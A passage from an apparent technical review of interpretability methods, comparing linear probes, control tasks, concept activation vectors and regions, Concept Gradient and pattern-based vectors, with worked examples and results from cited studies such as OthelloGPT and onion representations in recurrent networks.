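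Language models may add such coordinates even when they have no obvious use for them. Whether a₁ and a₂ have different signs is an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one researcher found linear probes that could read the XOR of unrelated properties of a text from the language model LLaMA-2-13B. Another participant tried something similar on a different model and got over 90 percent accuracy on each property but at most 75 percent on their XOR, which is the best a line can do on the four points. A third suggested that the model computes each property slightly differently when the other is present. In thousands of dimensions, a probe would be able to detect such a difference even if it were small, as long as it was systematic.

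Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) state in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that one flat boundary separates a concept exactly when the convex hull of the activations with the concept doesn't meet the convex hull of those without it. The convex hull of a set of points contains the points and everything between them, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. In the four-point case, the hulls are the two diagonals, which cross at the origin, so no single line separates them. Several boundaries together can separate concepts that one can't. In this case, the concept's two points lie in a strip between two parallel lines, and the other two points lie outside it.

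Zhang and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations using a large set of neurons, few of which are active at once. In the simpler type, each neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary. For a cluster of points surrounded by other clusters, the best single neuron had an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.405, and seven neurons together reached 0.887. But a cluster on the outside also needed several neurons, scoring 0.475 with one and 0.996 with three, even though one flat boundary can separate it perfectly. A concept may therefore need several neurons because of which boundaries the autoencoder happened to learn.

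In their real data, which include review sentences rated one to five stars, a linear classifier made the fewest errors at picking out one-star sentences and the most at picking out four-star ones. This hints that the ratings may be in order along a line, where a single cut can't isolate a value near the middle, but we would also expect it if four-star sentences simply read like five-star ones.

### Many dimensions and few examples

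There are 16 ways to label the corners of a square as "present" or "absent", and a line can separate 14 of them. The exceptions are the two labellings in which adjacent corners always differ. Four points in three dimensions have no such exceptions unless they lie in one plane. More generally, points are in general position if they have no special alignment, such as three on one line or four in one plane. If n such points lie in d dimensions, and n is at most d + 1, a flat boundary can separate every possible labelling. This is because a probe has d weights and an offset, so making it output exactly 1 or −1 at each point means solving n equations with at least n unknowns. Even when n is 2(d + 1), half of all labellings are still separable, by a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965.

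A typical concept activation vector uses far fewer examples than that. With 30 striped pictures, 30 random ones and 100,000 numbers per activation, a flat boundary almost certainly exists for every one of the 2⁶⁰ possible labellings, including one chosen at random. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that logistic regression classified every training example correctly for all 148 concepts tested, which reflects the number of dimensions more than the concepts themselves.

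A probe trained on coin-toss labels gets about 50 percent accuracy on new examples, so accuracy on held-out examples (those kept out of training) is much better evidence than accuracy on the training examples. But it can mislead when the collection is small. In the LessWrong discussion of XORs, some probes got well under 50 percent on held-out statements about cities, where a probe that had learned nothing would be expected to get about 50. There were 3,000 statements and 5,120 numbers per activation. The researcher attributed the low scores to the full set having equal numbers of true and false statements. If the statements mentioning India happened to be mostly true in the training part, they had to be mostly false in the rest, and a probe that had learned this accidental pattern would get them wrong. Held-out accuracy can also be too high, when near-copies of training examples end up in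 the held-out set.

### Control labels

A probe can also do well on new examples by detecting something that goes with the concept rather than the concept itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve this way. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

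A linear probe was right 97.2 percent of the time on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. So even a linear probe can memorise most of an arbitrary dictionary, and some of its accuracy on the real task may come from memorisation too. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. At ELMo's second layer, accuracy was slightly lower, at 96.6 percent, but selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points, possibly because individual words were harder to identify there.

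*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Two earlier papers give reasons for more caution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so only the control task rewards pure memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task fell substantially when researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. How much a probe can memorise therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and a difference in selectivity can come from either.

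Control labels are most useful when they preserve the shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether probes predicting success from a language model's activations relied on position in the text, by shuffling the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, on average by 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The contrast was even clearer in *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studied small networks trained on formal tasks. For parity (whether a count is odd or even), probes with shuffled labels scored between 49.8 and 50.2 percent, while real probes scored at least 99.97 percent.

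### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar don't require a flat boundary. They assume only that the activation space is smooth with respect to the concept, meaning that two activations close together in a region where activations are common should either both have the concept or both lack it. The activations with the concept can then form several separate clusters, like the tigers and zebras.

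To make "close" precise, they use a kernel κ(h, h′), a function that is larger the nearer h is to h′. With N examples p₁, …, p_N that have the concept and N examples q₁, …, q_N that lack it, the concept density at an activation h is

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, p_n) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, q_n) .$$

The density is positive where examples with the concept are nearer or more numerous. One possible kernel for the four points is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/4), where ‖h − h′‖ is the distance between the activations. At (1, 1), the two examples with the concept contribute (1 + 0.14)/2 = 0.57 and the two without it contribute (0.37 + 0.37)/2 = 0.37, so the density is 0.20. It is also 0.20 at (−1, −1) and −0.20 at the other two corners, so its sign is right at all four points. If the kernel is instead the dot product h · h′, the density is the projection of h on the difference-of-means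 vector, which is zero for these points.

In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector classifier with the kernel, because it needs to keep only some of the examples. The part of activation space that the classifier labels "present" is the concept activation region. TCAR, the counterpart of the TCAV score, is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall in that region.

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared kernel classifiers with linear ones on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds. For each concept, they trained the classifiers on 200 examples with it and 200 without it, then tested them on 100 new examples. The kernel classifiers were substantially more accurate, averaging 93 percent across 112 bird attributes at the second-to-last layer of an Inception v3 network. The gap was widest in the deepest layers. The researchers explain this by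 Cover's theorem, since deep layers have fewer dimensions and a flat boundary is therefore less likely to exist.

This explanation is incomplete, because the theorem is about fitting training examples and the reported accuracy is for new ones. A linear classifier with about as many weights as training examples can do badly on new examples even when a good flat boundary exists, so some of the gap may come from having only 400 training examples. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) also studied bird attributes in Inception v3 and found that linear classifiers generally became more accurate towards the last layer.

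Crabbé and van der Schaar also checked how well each score matched the true share of a class's inputs that show the concept. TCAR's correlations were 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, while TCAV's were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. The test favours TCAR by design, because TCAR is the share of inputs that a classifier labels as having the concept, so any accurate classifier will score well. TCAV measures the concept's influence on the class's logit, and a network can ignore a concept that every member of the class has.

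In their medical example, they trained a network on records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it, then looked for the five grades that doctors use. Classifiers with a linear kernel recognised each grade with 90 to 100 percent accuracy on new patients. The grades were not among the network's inputs, but doctors calculate them from two scores that were, so the classifiers may have needed to do little more than recover those two scores.

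### Concept Gradient

Bai and colleagues keep the idea of sensitivity but let the direction of the concept vary from place to place. Write f(a) for the output that the later layers compute from an activation a, and g(a) for the amount of the concept, which may be any smooth function of a. If everything were a single number, the effect of the concept on the output would follow from the chain rule: divide the rate at which f changes with a by the rate at which g changes with a. Concept Gradient extends this to many dimensions with the pseudo-inverse, a form of division that also works for matrices without an ordinary inverse:

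$$\mathrm{CG}(a) = \nabla g(a)^{\dagger}\, \nabla f(a), \qquad \text{and for one concept} \qquad \mathrm{CG}(a) = \frac{\nabla g(a) \cdot \nabla f(a)}{\|\nabla g(a)\|^2} .$$

If g is linear, its gradient is the same vector v everywhere and the formula becomes v · ∇f(a)/‖v‖². The sensitivity from a concept activation vector is v · ∇f(a)/‖v‖. The two differ only by the constant factor ‖v‖, so they always have the same sign and give the same TCAV score.

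The difference appears in the four-point case. Let the amount of the concept be g = a₁a₂ and the output be 3g, so one more unit of the concept always adds 3 to the output. The gradient of g is (a₂, a₁), which points along (1, 1) at one corner and along (−1, 1) at another. Concept Gradient gives a sensitivity of 3 at all four corners, while a fixed vector (0.71, 0.71) gives 4.2 at (1, 1), −4.2 at (−1, −1) and 0 at the other two.

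Bai and colleagues first tested Concept Gradient on a small network with two inputs between −1.65 and 1.65. The concepts were sin(0.54x₀) and sin(0.92x₁), and the output was 0.36 times one plus 0.23 times the other, so those multipliers are the correct values for the concepts' importance. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and between 0.035 and 0.066 for concept activation vectors, depending on the layer. Both sine curves rise steadily over this range, so a threshold on the input perfectly separates high amounts of each concept from low ones, although Bai and colleagues present this as a case in which linear separability fails. The example shows that a single vector can give the wrong size for a concept's effect even when the concept can be read out and its amounts ranked correctly.

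In their larger test, they ranked the 112 bird attributes by importance for each photograph and counted how many of the bird's real attributes were in the top 30. Concept Gradient found 98 percent of them in all three networks tested, and TCAV found between 61 and 73 percent. As with TCAR, a method can score well on this test by recognising which attributes are present, whether or not the network used them.

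### Probes that learn the concept themselves

Without the restriction to a flat boundary, a probe may learn to compute the concept instead of reading it from the activations. Hewitt and Liang note that if the activations keep all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. Their probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units did barely better than the linear probe on parts of speech, at 97.3 percent. On the random tags, though, it scored 92.8 percent to the linear probe's 71.2, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

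The objection is especially strong against Concept Gradient. Bai and colleagues get the concept function g by copying the network and retraining some of its layers on the concept labels, so g may contain knowledge the original network never had. When they retrained only the last layer, which is linear, Concept Gradient did no better than the best concept activation vectors, but it did better when they retrained more layers.

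*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) gives a clear example of a probe doing the computation instead of the model. It used probes to look for quantities such as volatility in forecasting models. Probes with a hidden layer already reached their best scores at the first step, where the model has only multiplied the raw data by a matrix. These probes could undo the multiplication and apply the formula for volatility. Linear probes improved only after later processing. The models compute their forecast as a linear function of the final activations, so a linear probe tests whether a quantity is in a form that the last step can use.

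A linear probe can still miss information that is there, so researchers now often run both kinds. If many concepts had curved boundaries, flexible probes should win by a wide margin, and in most recent comparisons they don't:

- In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), probes looked for dictionary forms and grammatical endings of words in language models. In five of the six languages, flexible probes were generally no more selective than linear ones, and often less. Turkish was the exception.
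- *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared the two kinds on two sets of mathematics questions. With 565 examples, flexible probes were worse in 11 of 12 comparisons. With 15,384 examples, they were better in all 12, but only by 0.007 to 0.032 in F1.
- In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), flexible probes were more accurate overall, but the pattern across models and layers stayed the same.

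The mathematics results suggest that small datasets can hide a modest curved component, so equal scores for linear and flexible probes on a few hundred examples aren't strong evidence for a flat boundary. A higher score for the flexible probe also needs checking. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed the image-and-text model CLIP for spatial relations in captions, such as "left of". A flexible probe improved the score by up to 0.214 in the early layers. It gained 0.218 when given only a list of the words in the caption, so the improvement probably came from the probe's own computation. The improvement had disappeared by the tenth layer, which suggests that the model had lost the relation rather than stored it in a curved form.

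### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known apparent failure of linear probes happened because researchers probed for the wrong concept. They were studying OthelloGPT, the small model mentioned earlier, which learned to predict legal Othello moves without ever seeing the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that probes with a hidden layer could recover which squares were black, white or empty far better than linear probes could, so the board seemed to be a clear example of nonlinear representation.

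In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but changed the labels from black and white to "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent). The table gives the percentage accuracy at four of the eight layers.

| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on a network with random weights | 37.0 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
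| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Hidden layer: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

This is the four-point case. One coordinate is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the other is 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A piece is black at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white at the other two corners. Both coordinates can be perfectly readable by a linear probe even when colour isn't. The linear score of 75 percent for colour is also only slightly better than guessing the colour of each piece. In an average position, a little under half of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified the empty squares and guessed at random on the others would score about 73 percent.

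*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports nearly the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8 percent at the first layer to 99.5 percent at the last. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model uses the directions. They added the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations to change the owner of a piece, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors over 1,000 positions fell from 2.72 without the change to 0.10 with it. The earlier method, which edits activations using the nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12 errors.

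Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. In their example, a model that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly, and the choice between these concepts is almost arbitrary. Newton's law uses the square. Whether activations for a graded concept lie evenly spaced along a straight line may therefore depend on the scale people use to measure it.

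The same reasoning could excuse any failure, since a defender of the hypothesis can always reply that the researchers had the wrong concept. In Othello the reply was convincing because Nanda and colleagues named the right concept, and it passed tests of readability and effect. The reply doesn't support the hypothesis when nobody can name a better concept.

### Symbols stored by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a case in which renaming doesn't seem to help. They trained gated recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. These networks read one symbol at a time and update a single list of numbers. The smallest networks, with lists of 48 or 64 numbers, stored every position in the same dimensions and used the size of a symbol's vector, instead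 of its direction, to record the position.

Suppose a network stores a pair of symbols as one number, the first symbol plus a tenth of the second, where A is 1 and B is −1. The pairs AA, AB, BA and BB become 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. The sign gives the first symbol. The second symbol is A at 1.1 and −0.9 and B at 0.9 and −1.1, so no threshold gets more than three of the four right. No threshold separates matching pairs from mismatched ones either, because the matching pairs are at both ends and the mismatched ones are in the middle. But if the network outputs the first symbol and then subtracts its value, it is left with 0.1 when the second symbol is A and −0.1 when it is B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

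To find out how each network stored its symbols, the researchers tried to replace one symbol in the stored list and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. The table shows how often each of three replacement methods succeeded.

| Numbers in the list | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dimensions for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
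| Separate dimensions for each pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same dimensions, different sizes | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

All the networks could do the task, the smallest with 95 percent accuracy. The evidence for onions is that the two linear methods failed in the small networks. The success of the size-based method isn't evidence for them, because that method also works in large networks that have separate dimensions for each position. Probes gave the same result. In the networks with 64 numbers, linear probes and ordinary probes with a hidden layer both failed to recover the sequence, but a probe designed to peel off the symbols in order recovered it with 98 percent accuracy. So when a linear probe and a flexible one do equally well, the network may still hold information that neither can read.

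This is a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but a narrow one. Onions work when the network needs the symbols in a fixed order, but they don't let it read an arbitrary position. In these experiments, small networks used only onions, while the largest used separate dimensions. Csordás and colleagues did not look for onions in any transformer, but they suspect that large language models are under similar pressure, because these models represent far more features than they have dimensions.

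## Whether the classifier's vector points where the concept grows

The vector perpendicular to a classifier's flat boundary may not point in the direction activations move when someone adds the concept to an input, even when the boundary separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. Training minimises the classifier's errors, and the weights that produce the fewest errors often rely partly on activations unrelated to the concept.

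### The best weights when the noise is correlated

Suppose the activations without a concept scatter around one mean, and the activations with it scatter in the same way around another. Let δ be the vector from the first mean to the second, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the scatter, which lists the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Any variation within a group counts as noise, including variation caused by other concepts.

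If we project the activations on a vector w, the two means end up w · δ apart, and the variance within each group is wᵀΣw. The groups overlap least when the squared gap is as large as possible relative to the variance, so the best w maximises

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma w} .$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that Σw has to be proportional to δ, which gives

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

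If the noise is normally distributed and the groups are the same size, no classifier of any kind makes fewer errors on average than the one with these weights.

For example, suppose a layer has two numbers, and the concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone, so δ = (1, 0). Both numbers have noise with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} .$$

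The classifier's vector is about 39 degrees away from the concept's own shift. The second number is unrelated to the concept but correlated with the noise in the first, so when the second is high, noise has probably raised the first too. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6 and leaves the gap between the means at 1. Accuracy rises from 69 percent, for a threshold on the first number alone, to 80 percent.

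The vector (1, −0.8) is therefore the right one for detecting the concept. But using it to add the concept lowers the second number by 0.8 for every unit added to the first, which no real increase in the concept would do. The angle between w and δ is always below 90 degrees, because w · δ is always positive for these weights. Putting more of the concept into an input therefore still raises the projection onto w on average, so good readings don't show that the vector is wrong for adding the concept.

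Researchers who study brain scans encountered this problem earlier. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* explains that a classifier's weights may reflect correlations among its inputs instead of the underlying brain activity. It converts the weights w into a vector a with a formula from Haufe and colleagues, a = Σw, where Σ is now the covariance of all the inputs. In the example, multiplying (1, −0.8) by the noise covariance gives (0.36, 0), which points in the direction of the concept's shift. Using the covariance of all the inputs instead changes only the vector's length.

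### Predicting the activations from the label

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the same idea to concept activation vectors. They call a classifier's weight vector a filter, and everything in the activations that is unrelated to the concept a distractor. A filter predicts the label from the activations. They reverse this and fit the activations as a linear function of the label, which gives a pattern-based CAV:

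$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2\, n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(a_i - \bar{a})(t_i - \bar{t}) .$$

Here aᵢ is the activation of example i, tᵢ is its label, ā and t̄ are their means, n is the number of examples and σₜ² is the variance of the labels. With labels of 0 and 1, the formula reduces to the difference-of-means vector. Noise independent of the label averages out, even when its parts are strongly correlated.

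The pattern formula also works when t is a measured amount, so it can be used for graded concepts. A regression concept vector predicts the amount from the activations, so it is a filter too. If each extra unit of the concept in the example shifts the activation by (1, 0), the regression still gives a vector along (1, −0.8), while the pattern formula gives (1, 0).

Pahde and colleagues proved that two changes can turn a filter away from the concept's shift. One is the change of units described earlier, which rescales a displacement and a probe's weights in opposite ways. Rescaling the activations before training helps, but they note that users commonly skip it. The other is a distractor at an angle to the concept. If the concept's shift is (1, 0), the distractor points along (sin τ, cos τ) and the remaining noise has variance σ² in each number, the weights with the least noise are proportional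 to

$$\left(1,\; -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}\right) .$$

The second weight is zero only when the distractor is parallel or perpendicular to the concept's shift.

To test this in real networks, the researchers used images in which they controlled the concept. They printed timestamps on 1 percent of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset, and brightened 20 percent of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, with all other parts random. For each image, they made a second version that differed only in the concept, and took the difference between the two activations as the true direction for that image. They measured a vector's directional accuracy as its average cosine similarity to these differences, and also measured how well projections onto the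 vector separated images with the concept from images without it.

The pattern vectors matched the true directions better than a support vector machine's weights did, in all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16 and on all three datasets. The support vector machine separated the images better, as the theory predicts. Mislabelled examples quickly degraded the classifiers' vectors but hardly affected the pattern vectors. The test favours patterns by design, because the true directions are also defined as differences between activations with and without the concept. It shows that patterns are better estimates of how activations move, but not whether the network responds to that movement.

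### The effect on TCAV scores and on correcting networks

A wrong vector can produce a wrong TCAV score (the share of a class's inputs for which a small step along the vector raises the class's logit). Suppose the logit in the two-number example is the second number. Adding the concept never changes that number, so the concept has no influence on the logit. The classifier's vector, scaled to length one, is (0.78, −0.62), so the sensitivity is −0.62 for every input and the score is 0. A score of 0 normally means that the concept consistently lowers the class's logit. In a similar simulation by Pahde and colleagues, where the concept also had no influence, the sensitivity to the pattern vector was always zero, but the sensitivity to the filter depended on the angle of the distractor.

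They then computed scores for the cartoon birds. A network can recognise the birds' classes only by their defining parts, so the scores should be far from the neutral 0.5. In the networks VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern vectors gave scores at the maximum distance from 0.5, while the classifiers' vectors gave scores closer to it. In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum. Most of the classifiers were more than 90 percent accurate on new images, so the accuracy check that users normally rely on would have missed the problem. However, the researchers measured only the distance from 0.5, so a vector that consistently gave the wrong sign would also have counted as perfect.

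Their last test used the vectors to stop networks from relying on shortcuts. They trained networks on the images with timestamps or extra brightness, then trained them further while penalizing the square of their sensitivity to the shortcut's vector. The table gives the percentage accuracy on test images that all contained the shortcut. For the classifiers, it shows the best of four types (lasso, ridge, logistic regression and support vector machine).

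| Network | Brightness: uncorrected | Best classifier vector | Pattern vector | Timestamp: uncorrected | Best classifier vector | Pattern vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 50 | 70 | 75 | 28 | 37 | 69 |
| ResNet50 | 48 | 55 | 59 | 51 | 69 | 71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 46 | 75 | 75 | 55 | 67 | 72 |
| Vision transformer | 38 | 62 | 61 | 67 | 72 | 73 |

The pattern vector was the best or within a point of the best everywhere, but in most cases it made little practical difference compared with a well-chosen classifier. Only one of its eight gains over the best classifier was large. In VGG16 with timestamps, it reduced the share of the decision that came from the timestamp's pixels from 62 to 26 percent, while the best classifier reduced it to 54 percent. Correcting VGG16 for brightness with the support vector machine also lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 78 to 69 percent,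 while the pattern vector left it at 78. For sticking plasters, a shortcut that was already in the skin-cancer data, all the methods were within three points of each other in every network.

### When the two vectors agree

The classifier's vector and the difference of means point the same way whenever Σδ is a multiple of δ. This holds if the noise along the concept's shift is uncorrelated with the noise at right angles to it, as it is when the noise is equally strong in every direction. A strong penalty on large weights also brings the two directions closer together.

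In language models, the angle between the classifier's vector and the difference of means varies by concept and model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the weights of a logistic regression with the difference of means. For compassion, the average cosine similarity across layers was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. A cosine of 0.80 corresponds to 37 degrees, about the same angle as in the worked example.

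The study suggests that logistic regression may be the better choice in such difficult cases because it separates the groups better. That is a good reason to use it for deciding when to intervene, which is one of its uses there. But better separation isn't evidence that adding the vector makes the model more honest.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) makes the opposite recommendation, which is to use the difference of means rather than a classifier's weights to find a direction that separates true from false statements. Suppose truth shifts activations by (1, 0) and another feature, whose direction isn't at right angles to the direction for truth, shifts them by (0.6, 0.8). The other feature has no effect on a classifier's score only if the weights are a multiple of (0.8, −0.6). The weights will therefore approach that direction if the other feature varies a lot, even though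 it is 37 degrees from the direction for truth. If the other feature is equally common in true and false statements, the difference of means is still (1, 0).

In their experiments, difference-of-means vectors classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and changed the model's output more when added to the activations. *MURANO* (2026), a software library for such experiments, reproduced the intervention. Adding the vector to false statements closed 88 percent of the gap between the model's scores for true and false statements, and subtracting it from true ones closed 98 percent. The original figures were 85 and 97 percent.

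### Vectors from pairs at the boundary

A classifier uses one flat boundary, and a difference of means uses only two averages. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, argues that the shape of the border between two concepts reflects much of how they are related, and builds a vector from that border. An algorithm searches for pairs of activations, one from each concept, that are close neighbours across the border. It subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and scales the result to length one, giving an arrow roughly perpendicular to the border there. The concept boundary vector is the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to these arrows, which is in effect their average direction.

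Walker tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using each digit as a concept and finding a vector for every change from one digit to another. In almost all cases, a small step along the boundary vector raised the new digit's logit more than a step along an ordinary CAV did. It also lowered the old digit's logit more. Adding the vector from 1 to 2 to the vector from 2 to 3 should give something close to the vector from 1 to 3, and this worked more often for boundary vectors than for CAVs.

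Walker found that boundary vectors changed zeros into twos with smaller steps than CAVs did, for activations throughout the cluster, which suggests that the vectors fit more than the few activations at the border. This may not carry over to concepts like stripes, because zero and two are the network's own output classes, and training shaped the border between them directly. If the two groups overlap, as in the example with correlated noise, neighbours from opposite groups can lie in almost any direction from each other, and averaging those directions reveals little about the concept. Walker also compared the vectors only with CAVs, so the results don't show whether boundary vectors improve on a difference of means. Even a vector that changes the network's answer in the shortest step may not point the way activations move when the concept grows.

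### Concepts that occur together

Averaging removes only noise that is independent of the label, so a difference-of-means vector can point in the wrong direction when another feature is correlated with the label. The pattern formula can't fix this. Suppose each photograph is represented by two numbers, and a timestamp raises the first by 1 while a white box raises the second by 1. If the box appears in 50 percent of the photographs with a timestamp and 10 percent of those without, the difference of means for "timestamp" is (1, 0.4), which is 22 degrees away from the timestamp's actual direction, (1, 0).

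A classifier can come closer to the concept's own shift here. Within each group, the box appears in some photographs and not in others, which adds an average of 0.17 to the variance of the second number. If the rest of the noise has a variance of 0.1 in each number and there are equally many photographs with and without a timestamp, the best weights are proportional to (1, 0.15), which is 8 degrees from the concept's own shift. The classifier gives the second number less weight because it is noisier. So neither method is always closer.

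Researchers can avoid the problem if they can make matched pairs, such as the same photograph with and without a timestamp. As *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, subtracting one member of each pair from the other cancels whatever the two share. For many concepts, such as beards in photographs of celebrities, no such pairs exist.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, instead adjust the vectors after computing them. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, beards and neckties often appear together, and their vectors point in similar directions. The method starts from pattern vectors and trains all of them together, minimising

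$$L = L_{\mathrm{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top} - I\rVert_F^2 .$$

L_CAV measures how badly the vectors fit their own concepts. Each row of C is one concept's vector. When the vectors have length one, CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the double bars with the F and the square mean the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when all the vectors are at right angles to each other, and α sets its weight. A variant gives chosen pairs, such as beard and necktie, a larger weight than the rest.

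In VGG16 and ResNet18, the vectors became almost perpendicular within 300 rounds of training, and on average they separated images with and without their concepts nearly as well as before. Separation improved most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". With a very large α, separation collapsed.

The researchers use this measure of separation as a proxy for whether the directions are correct. But Pahde and colleagues had found that classifiers' vectors separate better even though they point less accurately, so good separation is weak evidence of a correct direction.

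Their tests of what the vectors do are more informative. In the few pictures shown, adding the original "necktie" vector to the code of an image generator also added moustaches and glasses, while the adjusted vector added a necktie with fewer side effects. In a controlled test, they put timestamps on 40 percent of photographs of blond people and 0.5 percent of the others, and added white boxes at the rates in the example above. A network trained to recognise blond hair learned to rely on the timestamp. Removing the original timestamp vector from the network's activations slightly improved accuracy on photographs with timestamps but substantially reduced it on ordinary photographs. Removing the adjusted vector instead worked well on both.

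Because the method forces the vectors to be perpendicular, at least one of them will be wrong if the concepts' real shifts aren't perpendicular. Growing a beard and growing a moustache, for example, change some of the same features of a face, so their shifts may overlap even in a collection where the two occur together no more often than chance would predict.

### Three candidates for the true direction

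So far, the "true" direction has mostly meant the one activations move along when the concept is added to an input. It could also mean the direction that is best for reading the concept from activations, or the one the network uses to compute its output. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call the first of these the encoding direction and the second the decoding direction. They recommend decoding directions for working out what an activation represents, and encoding directions for testing how a concept influences the output. They say many earlier methods used decoding directions where encoding directions would have fitted better.

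The two-number example can show all three. Suppose the later layers add the two numbers to get the output, so the output rises fastest along (1, 1). The table gives each direction scaled to length one, its accuracy as a detector of the concept, and the change in the output from a step of length one along it.

| Direction | Vector | Accuracy | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the concept best | (0.78, −0.62) | 80% | 0.16 |
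| Activations move along it when the concept is added | (1, 0) | 69% | 1 |
| Raises the output fastest | (0.71, 0.71) | 60% | 1.41 |

The direction that gives the best readings has the least effect on the output, and the one that gives the worst readings has the most. But the last row doesn't isolate the concept, because half of its effect comes from the second number, which the concept never changes.

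Fabien, a researcher at the auditing organisation SaferAI, proposed a more specific test of what a network uses. The test starts with two sentences that differ only in the concept, such as "but her favorite color is" and the same words with "his". The tester runs the model on one sentence, but replaces the part of its activation along the candidate direction with the corresponding part from the other sentence. If the network uses that direction for gender, its predictions should match those for the other sentence. In the language model GPT-J, directions from ordinary probes mostly failed this test. Fabien's own method, which searches for the direction that does best on the test, did well even on French sentences, although the search had used only English ones.

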